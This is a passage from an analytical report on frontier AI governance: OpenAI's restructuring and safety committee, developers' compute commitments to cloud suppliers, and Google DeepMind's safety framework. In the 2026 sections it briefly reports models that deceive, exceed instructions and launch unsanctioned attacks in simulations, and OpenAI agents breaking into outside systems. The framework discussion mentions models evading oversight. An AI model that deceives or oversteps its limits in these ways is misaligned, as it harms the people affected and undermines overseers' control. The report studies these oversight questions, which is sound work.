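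Opposition to the restructuring grew in April 2025, when Not For Private Gain published an open letter to the attorneys general and twelve former employees asked a federal judge to hear their objections in Musk's lawsuit (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). One of the twelve, Todor Markov, called OpenAI's Charter "a smoke screen" that put no real check on the company's growth. He had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he had much of his savings in OpenAI shares and expected to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same.

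On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice (2025), in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, credits the decision to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. OpenAI's chair largely agreed, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that OpenAI had made "several changes as a result of those discussions", though he did not list them.

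It is unusual for both sides of a negotiation to give the same account of what caused a change, although officials like to take credit and companies like to look cooperative. OpenAI's managers may have had another motive, since nonprofit control could protect them from unwelcome shareholders as well as protect the mission. In February 2025, as Not For Private Gain notes, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk.

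The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity. California's attorney general supervises the state's charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a charity's beneficiaries under state law, and OpenAI says its beneficiaries are all of humanity. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers.

The investors' deadlines probably strengthened the officials' position. OpenAI needed to finish converting by the end of 2025 to secure the SoftBank round, and refusing the states' demands risked a lawsuit that could easily have run past that date.

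The investors also released their money even though the nonprofit kept control. Either they had never needed the nonprofit to give up control, or they decided to accept it in exchange for ordinary shares. Either way, the December plan would have removed more oversight than the financing required.

### The safety terms

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025, the day before the restructuring closed. Delaware issued a statement of no objection with largely matching conditions. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions across the two documents.

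On "safety and security issues", the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' interests. If a model failed a safety test and a month's delay would cost shareholders $2 billion, the directors could not count that loss as a reason to release it.

The rule limits the reasons directors may use but leaves the decision to them. A director who wanted an early launch for commercial reasons could probably still argue that a delay would harm the mission, perhaps because OpenAI needs revenue for safety research or because a less careful rival would take the lead.

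The memorandum places the SSC under the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety actions. The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit release. It could therefore block a risky model even if OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework enough for the model to pass. The memorandum also gives the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops models, but does not specify whether the committee can stop a training run.

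The committee's chair must be a member of the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. Zico Kolter, who already chaired the committee, may attend all PBC board and committee meetings and receives the information that PBC directors regularly get. He therefore has access to the company's plans without having a duty to its shareholders.

OpenAI must also give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum sets no minimum period for this notice, but OpenAI must give at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission. Notice gives officials time to object or prepare a lawsuit before the change takes effect, but it does not give the state a veto.

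### New safeguards and old ones

The SSC's power to stop a release predates the agreements. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations, and Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left that September (Morris, 2024). OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the SSC as an independent oversight committee chaired by Kolter. By February 2025, OpenAI was telling governments that the SSC could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

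According to the memorandum, the committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, more than three weeks before Jennings opened her review. The power to halt a release therefore already existed, and the officials secured its place in the new structure and made it harder to remove quietly. The table draws on the memorandum and on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old and new structures.

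| Matter | Before October 2025 | After October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | In safety and security decisions only |
| SSC can halt a release | Yes, under a board resolution | Yes, and OpenAI has confirmed it in an agreement with a state |
| SSC chair stays off the company's board | No separate PBC board existed | Required |
| Notice to California of changes to the SSC | No such agreement | Required in advance |
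| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | Only through safety approvals and its power over directors |
| Caps on investors' profits | Yes | None |

The restructuring was much better for safety oversight than the December 2024 plan. But the nonprofit gave up the general control of the business it had under OpenAI's previous structure, and kept authority over a narrower set of decisions, with better legal protection. Not For Private Gain similarly called the result a substantial improvement on the plan but still contrary to the charitable mission.

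OpenAI also agreed that the PBC would publish the Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to AGI. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". But the promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, so Not For Private Gain argues that the promise is not legally binding.

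### Who can enforce the terms

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. The memorandum sets no fines. It applies only to the state and OpenAI, so it gives employees and users no clear way to sue over a breach.

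Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could, in principle, also step in if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. This would be difficult to prove, because directors rarely write down that they put revenue first, and the states would need to show what the committee knew at the time. Not For Private Gain therefore wants the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasons for each important safety decision when it makes the decision. The group also asked OpenAI to publish the September 2024 resolution, which sets out the committee's powers more fully.

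A two-thirds shareholder vote can remove the PBC's directors, but shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26% of the shares at closing, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If the threshold counts all of these shares, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would have required about 90% of the remaining shares, including Microsoft's. This will get easier if new share sales dilute the nonprofit's stake. Shareholders cannot use this vote to remove members of the SSC, because those members hold their seats through the nonprofit.

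### The same people on both boards

At closing, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board; only Kolter did not. According to an Associated Press interview with Kolter carried by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, the SSC had four members, so the three besides Kolter must have been directors of the company they were overseeing.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. There is a reasonable case for this, because directors who serve on both boards know what the company is doing and can act quickly, and on safety they must put the mission first in either role.

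But the directors must first recognise a question as one of safety. Those who spend most of their meetings on sales and new funding may see a shorter testing schedule as an ordinary business matter, on which they are allowed to weigh shareholders' interests. The nonprofit's power to dismiss PBC directors is also weaker when the same people sit on both boards, because they would be dismissing themselves. California requires annual training for these directors, which may remind them of their duties, but they still have a conflict of interest.

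The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board tried to in 2023 by dismissing Altman, but reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors. That reversal supports Weissman's doubts about whether the directors would use their formal powers in the face of such opposition.

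The nonprofit also has a financial reason to want growth. Besides its 26% stake, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion, compared with about $500 billion at closing. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could bias the SSC towards speed. OpenAI responds that growth gives the nonprofit more to spend on its mission.

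Some critics thought the nonprofit should have received a much larger stake. Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left it with over half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. That would have given it more voting power relative to other shareholders, but also more to lose from a delay.

### The committee in 2026

On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It linked the appointment to the governance commitments it had made during the states' reviews. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, then founded a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. He attends board meetings of the public benefit corporation (PBC) only as a non-voting observer.

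His arrival meets Delaware's condition that, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors not sit on the PBC's board. It may not meet California's condition, which requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, one of the seven would also have had to leave the PBC's board by late October 2026.

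In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A committee member with these views seems more likely to object to a release, though he has only one vote.

OpenAI slowed and cancelled work on safety grounds that year, but the public evidence does not show that the SSC ordered it to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains that model's delays, does not mention the SSC, and neither does its *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later when Astra launched. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) reported that the SSC had the final say on releases, including Astra, and that Kolter had not commented publicly on recent incidents in which OpenAI's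 agents broke into outside computer systems.

Later in September OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026). The news came just before OpenAI's annual developer event, when a new model would have been especially useful to its sales staff.

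The SSC may have forced this decision, approved it or only been told about it. OpenAI's staff may also have cancelled the model because they expected the committee to refuse it, in which case the committee would have influenced the decision without using its power. Minutes of the committee's meetings could show which of these happened.

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make it alone, given the financial rewards for having the best model. He also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the Astra model already on sale made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI had called that model "our most aligned model to date". If the committee did review that release, it allowed a model that behaved worse in outside tests than OpenAI's own tests had suggested.

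The SSC also depends on employees to tell it about problems. After the Hugging Face incident, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, wrote to the committee and two of the company's advisory bodies. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work openly with outside experts. If they are right, the committee might not hear about a problem that would justify stopping a release, even if it has full authority to stop one.

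## Dependence on cloud and chip suppliers

If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halts a release, the company's orders for computing power still stand. Frontier developers place these orders years ahead, before anyone knows how capable or dangerous the resulting models will be. The orders can make delaying a release more expensive, even if the supplier has no opinion about safety.

A shortage of computing power can also affect safety work. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The company had to limit how much customers could use Claude. Safety tests and monitoring also need computing power, so a developer that is short of it may have to divert some from paying customers or from training.

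### Purchase commitments

In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In return it secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear power plants, mostly on Amazon's own Trainium AI chips. Anthropic's 2023 contract with AWS reportedly required it to spend $4 billion over five years, so its average yearly commitment has grown about twelvefold.

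OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's announcement does not give a timetable for the spending or specify whether OpenAI must pay for capacity it does not use. In February 2026, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with AWS, GeekWire reported.

Anthropic's terms with its cloud suppliers are clearer because it had to describe them to prospective shareholders. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), it must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft a combined $276.2 billion or more, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. It pays each company only as the capacity is delivered, so if a data centre is late, Anthropic pays later.

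| Developer | Supplier | Commitment | Published payment terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | Owed regardless of use, once Google delivers |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Owed regardless of use, once Amazon delivers |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Owed regardless of use, once Microsoft delivers |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice |
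| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion on top of earlier orders | No timetable in the announcement |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $138 billion, including the earlier contract | Cloud contract not in the public filings |

Fixed costs of this kind give a developer a reason to grow, because they take up a smaller share of revenue as revenue rises. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, but 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. The prospectus attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity that Anthropic had ordered in advance.

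If a company's sales fall, those costs take up a larger share of its revenue. With half the revenue, they would have come to 110% of it. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons and a rival did not, Anthropic could lose customers and still owe its suppliers the same amount.

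### The cost of a three-month halt

Suppose Anthropic's AWS commitment were exactly $100 billion, paid in equal instalments of $10 billion a year. If a test revealed a dangerous capability and Anthropic used none of the AWS capacity for three months, it would still owe about $2.5 billion for those months.

Anthropic would owe the $2.5 billion whether or not it halted, so the commitment makes halting more expensive only by removing a saving. Suppose a halt also lost $4 billion in sales. A developer that paid only for the computing it used would save $2.5 billion and lose $1.5 billion overall, while Anthropic would lose the full $4 billion.

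The loss in the example is exaggerated. Few safety pauses stop everything, and OpenAI kept serving customers when it paused some of its training in August 2026. Anthropic could also keep serving customers, or use the idle chips to test the model and develop safeguards. That research would cost little extra because Anthropic would already have paid for the computing. It might also resell spare capacity if its contract allows.

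Anthropic is also unlikely to pay in equal instalments. It expected to have nearly 1 gigawatt of the possible 5 gigawatts of new AWS capacity by the end of 2026, so its early bills are probably smaller than its later ones.

But the example includes only one supplier. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for purchases and leases, mostly for computing, in the twelve months from October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about $17.7 billion a quarter, seven times the figure in the example. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was a little over $11.5 billion, so it needs rapid growth or investors' money to pay these bills. It could probably afford to delay one model for a few weeks, but a long halt to all its business would threaten its survival.

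### Investment that arrives in stages

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March and $35 billion to follow. According to filings that GeekWire reviewed, Amazon may buy the remaining shares at any time, but must buy them if OpenAI holds a public offering or if a milestone redacted from the public version is met. This obligation expires at the end of 2028, or sooner if the companies' collaboration agreement ends.

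The secret milestone for the $35 billion payment could be a sales figure, an amount of computing or a technical achievement. Some reporters guessed that it was AGI, but Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". Holding back a model for safety reasons could postpone the payment if the milestone is a sales figure, but might make no difference if it is the opening of a data centre.

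A public offering affects when Amazon must pay OpenAI. The payment is due no sooner than four weeks after OpenAI notifies Amazon of a confidential filing, and no sooner than five business days after OpenAI publishes its prospectus. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 but postponed its listing, partly, Altman said, to work on safety. If Amazon had not already paid, the postponement may have delayed a very large payment.

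Amazon is also investing in Anthropic in stages, with $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later. Anthropic's announcement mentions no conditions, but the investment website inter.capital says the later money is tied to milestones, which it doesn't name. The chipmaker AMD plans to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and to supply it with 2 gigawatts of AMD chips starting in early 2027, according to Forkast.

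In each of these deals, the investor is also a supplier. If later investment depends on how much computing the developer uses, a halt could cost the developer both sales and funding. The published terms do not establish that any payment depends on computing use, and none mentions safety tests.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their partnership contracts and related internal documents. FTC staff reported a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff were studying competition, not safety. The documents run to September 2024, and the staff blacked out or anonymised much of the detail. Two commissioners supported parts of the report and dissented from others, as Ferguson (2025) explained in *Concurring and Dissenting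 Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

The staff found that the developers had to spend much of their partners' investment on the partners' own clouds, a practice the report calls "circular spending". Google, for example, had reportedly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership.

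A cloud company said it ran little risk by building for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally. A supplier in that position would lose little if a developer cut its order, at least while computing is scarce. It would also risk less by enforcing the contract or ending the deal.

At least one contract effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. This could help or harm safety. A developer might want to release a model to a small group of its own customers first, to watch closely for misuse. Unless the contract exempted limited trials, the developer could have to offer the model on the partner's cloud as well. But if the cloud company was not ready, the requirement could delay the launch and give testers more time.

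Some cloud companies had the right to consult with a developer or receive advance notice of important decisions, and they used these rights to varying degrees. The report does not describe a cloud company using them to change a safety test.

Several contracts also gave the cloud company access to the developer's models or methods, so the cloud company might be able to carry on if the developer paused. The staff quote Nadella on Microsoft's ability to continue if OpenAI disappeared. During the November 2023 board crisis, he said, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

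Changing suppliers takes time. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure in July 2019 and seems to have still been moving them 17 months later. Amazon and Google also design chips that, at the time of the study, customers could use only through their clouds. A developer using these chips would have to rewrite some of its software for another kind of chip if it left. It probably couldn't do this in time if its supplier threatened to cut off its computing the following month.

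### The UK's test of "material influence"

The CMA, the UK's competition regulator, can investigate a deal that gives one company enough control over another. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, British merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is "material influence", at which a company can affect another's commercial policy, for example by vetoing proposals. The next, de facto control, requires the power to determine that policy. The highest, full legal control, comes from owning a controlling interest.

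When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) assesses whether one company has material influence over another, it considers how the relationship works in practice as well as votes and board seats. A contract to supply computing can give the supplier material influence if it makes the developer dependent enough, but not every such contract does. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA accepted that Microsoft lacked material influence over Mistral, a French AI developer.

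Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had not since gained de facto control, so there was no new merger to review. But it also found that Microsoft could use its supply of computing to exert "a high degree of influence over OpenAI".

The CMA had evidence that this power had effects in practice. Microsoft had done something, redacted in the published decision, that affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. This is good evidence that a supplier can change a developer's commercial decisions.

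The CMA's findings are weaker evidence about safety, which it did not investigate. In December 2023, OpenAI told the CMA that OpenAI alone decided which models to build and how to divide resources between research, safety work and products. At the time, OpenAI was arguing that Microsoft had no material influence over it. It later gave the CMA examples of Microsoft's leverage over five inputs critical to OpenAI's business, so its earlier statement warrants some caution.

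The CMA also examined Anthropic's two largest partnerships, with Amazon and Google, in 2024. In September it decided that it had no jurisdiction over the Amazon partnership because Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small, so it did not settle whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. In November it decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

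Those decisions are now a poor guide to how dependent Anthropic is. Its reported commitment to Google has grown from at least $3 billion to at least $121.3 billion. The CMA would be assessing a very different relationship today, although the increase does not prove that Google has gained material influence.

### SpaceX's contract with Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic pays monthly for this and for capacity at a second site. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026).

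Musk later described an even shorter commitment, a 180-day lease of Colossus 1 that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the capacity back. The prospectus passage doesn't mention a 180-day minimum, so the two accounts differ about the first six months but agree that either side could give 90 days' notice after that.

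Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity", Fortune (2026) reported. He also wrote that he had agreed to lease Anthropic the compute after spending time with its senior staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, according to Willison. The press release did not mention this right to reclaim the compute, and it is unclear whether the contract includes it.

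If the contract has a harm clause, it may add little, because SpaceX can already cancel without giving a reason. The clause would matter mainly if it let SpaceX act in less than 90 days. It could work as a safety check, since Anthropic would have to run its models in a way that satisfied an outsider. But SpaceX owns xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. If Musk withdrew the capacity, it would be hard to tell whether he did so because Claude was dangerous or because it was selling well.

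The short notice period also gives Anthropic some freedom. If it wanted to stop using SpaceX's chips during a long safety halt, it could cancel the contract and owe about $3.75 billion more, whereas its AWS commitment lasts ten years. A short contract makes it easier for a developer to get out of its earlier orders, though it also leaves the developer more exposed to its supplier's decisions.

Cloud companies usually have rules about what customers may do and can suspend customers that break them. A supplier could, in principle, use these rules to stop a developer from running a dangerous model. The FTC's list of the key terms in the three partnerships does not include such rules, so it is hard to know whether a supplier would apply its standard rules to a customer this large.

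### Whether several suppliers reduce the pressure

Anthropic can reasonably argue that no single supplier has much leverage over it. Google accounts for 44% of its minimum commitments to the three large cloud companies, Amazon for 40% and Microsoft for 16%. This mix gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller developer has, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres.

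The CMA thought that Microsoft might be less able to pressure OpenAI now that OpenAI can buy computing elsewhere. Similarly, if Amazon threatened to withhold chips unless Anthropic released a model sooner, Anthropic could move some work to Google. Amazon would also risk losing a customer worth more than $100 billion.

Having several suppliers protects a developer less during a shortage, because the other suppliers may have no capacity left to sell. Morningstar distinguishes capacity that a company has contracted for from capacity that has power and permits. Anthropic could have contracts with five suppliers and still be unable to replace one of them for months.

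Having several suppliers also does not reduce the total bill. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations come to $900.9 billion, about half of which it expects to incur by the end of 2030. Anthropic can refuse a demand from any one supplier more easily than OpenAI could when Microsoft was its only cloud provider, but it still needs enough sales to pay all its suppliers, even if none of them ever makes a demand.

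### Backers with stakes in rival developers

By April 2026, Amazon was using what GeekWire called "the same playbook" with both OpenAI and Anthropic. When one company takes business from a rival, an investor in both gains less than an investor in only the winner. Suppose a fund owns 10% of each of two developers, and one could take $1 billion of profit from the other by skipping a month of safety tests. The fund would make $100 million on one stake and lose $100 million on the other, while an investor that owned 10% of only the faster company would make $100 million.

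The fund therefore has less reason to want a race, quite apart from its greater exposure to an accident that damages the whole industry.

Amazon both owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic and sells them computing, and a race between the two developers would probably make them buy more of it. Together they have committed about $248 billion to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, while Amazon has invested or promised up to $83 billion in them. The commitments to AWS are revenue, not profit, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but Amazon could gain more from a race as a supplier than it would lose as a shareholder.

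A company that backs competing AI developers might struggle to slow the race between them, even if it wanted to. Amazon and Google, for example, have almost no voting rights at Anthropic. If a backer arranged for two competitors to delay their products together, all three might also face an investigation under competition law.

Direct evidence would require comparing how developers tested and released models before and after they gained a shared backer, while accounting for other changes. The FTC and CMA studies could not do this for the newest ties because they predate Amazon's investment in OpenAI and Microsoft's in Anthropic. Economists have studied shared ownership in other industries, such as airlines, and disagree about how much it weakens competition.

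Amazon's conduct in 2026 does not suggest that it was trying to slow the race between AI developers, because it helped one company it had invested in compete harder against another. In April OpenAI said that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep to not acquire enough compute". The following week Amazon, which had agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI two months earlier, announced a deal that would give Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity.

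Ordinary investment funds may provide a better test. Most large investors will end up holding all the big AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). These funds do not sell computing power to the developers, so they would have less to gain from a race than Amazon.

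## Google DeepMind's safety policy inside Google

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright, and Google pays its staff and provides its chips and data centres. Amazon and Microsoft, by contrast, can influence the developers they back only through contracts, shares and the supply of computing. DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's control by asking for an ethics board when they sold the company in 2014 and later seeking legal independence.

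### The ethics board promised in 2014

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. The investor Peter Thiel provided £1.4 million of its first £2 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 feature in The Economist's magazine 1843. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for his 2026 book *The Infinity Machine*, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Thiel's partners eventually stopped investing because DeepMind had no product.

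Google, Facebook and Elon Musk all wanted to buy DeepMind, so it could set conditions for a sale. Hassabis sold it to Google in January 2014, for $658 million according to Mallaby, or between $500 million and $600 million according to other accounts. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* reported that the deal depended on Google creating an ethics board.

Google did not mention the board when it announced the purchase, and the public learned of it through a leak. Senior DeepMind staff later confirmed that it existed. But The Guardian reported that three years after the purchase, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met.

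The 1843 feature described a stronger safeguard, an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that DeepMind and Google had reportedly signed. The agreement reportedly gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. The AGI clause in OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft had a similar purpose. Both depended on somebody deciding that AGI had arrived, so neither would have affected the release of an ordinary model. Google has not published the agreement, and it is unclear whether it still applies.

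DeepMind had the most bargaining power before it signed the sale to Google. Once Google owned the company, DeepMind could not turn to another buyer if Google neglected the board. Outsiders could not press the board's members to do their job either, because they did not know who the members were.

### The attempt to win independence

DeepMind's managers later negotiated with Google for a more independent structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021).

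The main reported obstacle was money. DeepMind's losses reached £477 million in 2019, according to The Verge Today. Its research had improved battery life on Android phones and cut energy costs in Google's data centres, but the financial benefits were unclear. Under a non-profit structure, Google might have kept paying for research without a claim to the profits.

DeepMind found it hard to leave Google because it depended on Google's money and had little income from outside Alphabet. One possible source of outside income was a hedge fund that Hassabis secretly built inside the company to compete with Jim Simons, the founder of a very successful trading firm, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). The fund would have needed enormous profits to replace Google's support, which Mallaby puts at nearly $1 billion a year. He considers the sale to Google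 a victory for DeepMind because it brought that money to London.

Singh reported that after the talks ended, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Google was funding that research and hoped to use it.

This is one of the clearest cases of a backer deciding who oversees safety. DeepMind asked for more independence, but Alphabet had the final say and refused. The reported reasons were mainly financial, so the refusal does not show that Google wanted weaker safety rules.

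Independence might also have protected DeepMind less than its managers hoped. OpenAI's nonprofit board legally controlled the company in November 2023 but still reinstated Sam Altman under pressure from staff and investors. An independent DeepMind would have needed funding for its research and computing, most likely from Google.

### LaMDA, ChatGPT and the merger with Google Brain

Google held back its own chatbot before ChatGPT came out. It demonstrated LaMDA, a model built for open-ended conversation, in May 2021, but offered the public only limited trials the following year. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told employees that Google had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation, CNBC reported.

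A large parent company can make a developer more careful because the parent has an established business to protect. But a chatbot that answers questions directly might lead people to click on fewer search advertisements, so Google had a commercial reason to delay releasing LaMDA even if it thought the model was safe.

ChatGPT increased the competitive disadvantage of waiting. Soon after its release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is war," and said OpenAI had "parked the tanks on our front lawn".

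In January 2023, The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept in releasing AI and to speed up its ethics reviews. Google opened Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to the public that March. Bloomberg reported in April that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, had overruled her team's assessment that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

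If Bloomberg's account is right, Google had a review process before it launched Bard, and the reviewers' objections did not decide the outcome.

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in April 2023 and put Hassabis in charge. He organised researchers into "strike teams", a method he knew from making video games, and had them work on shared code towards defined goals. TBPN Digest reported that within two and a half years, the merged group's Gemini models were outranking OpenAI's on benchmarks.

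Hassabis also wanted to beat OpenAI and might have moved just as fast at an independent company, so pressure from the parent company does not fully explain why DeepMind sped up. But the merger made delays more harmful to Google's business. DeepMind had been a research lab whose late projects did little harm to Google's sales. After the merger, the group that tested Gemini for dangerous capabilities was also responsible for delivering it to Google's products.

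Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not have to impress outside investors with its sales, so it could accept a long delay if Alphabet agreed.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, about a year after the merger. The current edition, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that accelerate AI research or undermine human control.

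The framework centers on critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added two lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight.

Suppose Google has trained a new Gemini model that is good at finding flaws in software. The framework would apply as follows.

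1. Before the model's first release outside Google, staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how much it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack.
2. If the results cross an alert threshold, which Google sets a little below the CCL, staff analyse how close the model is to the CCL. They involve outside experts "as needed" and draw up a response plan.
3. If the model has reached the CCL, they add safeguards, such as monitoring users or verifying their identity, and test whether people can get around them.
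4. They write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.
5. The "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before Google releases the model.

A model that reaches none of the thresholds does not need the final approval, though Google's other launch reviews still apply. An early test that misses a dangerous capability therefore also removes the step at which somebody could refuse the release. An updated model gets a full new assessment only if staff believe its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement.

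Google's staff also measure some of the risks using information that outsiders don't have. For example, a model reaches one critical capability level (CCL) if it has substantially accelerated AI progress, and Google may assess this partly from the speed of its own research.

For misuse risks, the approval rule covers releases outside Google but not internal use. For models that could accelerate AI research or undermine human control, it also covers "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research.

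The framework counts a release as external only if the model goes to someone outside Google. Google DeepMind can therefore give a model to the Search team for internal use without triggering the rule for external releases, but the rule applies if Search then offers the model to the public. A single company can apply one rule to both its lab and its product team. Microsoft and OpenAI apparently failed to apply a common rule with GPT-4 in India.

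Google can also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if a competitor's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. This resembles the clause OpenAI added to its framework in April 2025. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several developers measure risk against one another, all their standards could gradually weaken.

### Who can stop a release

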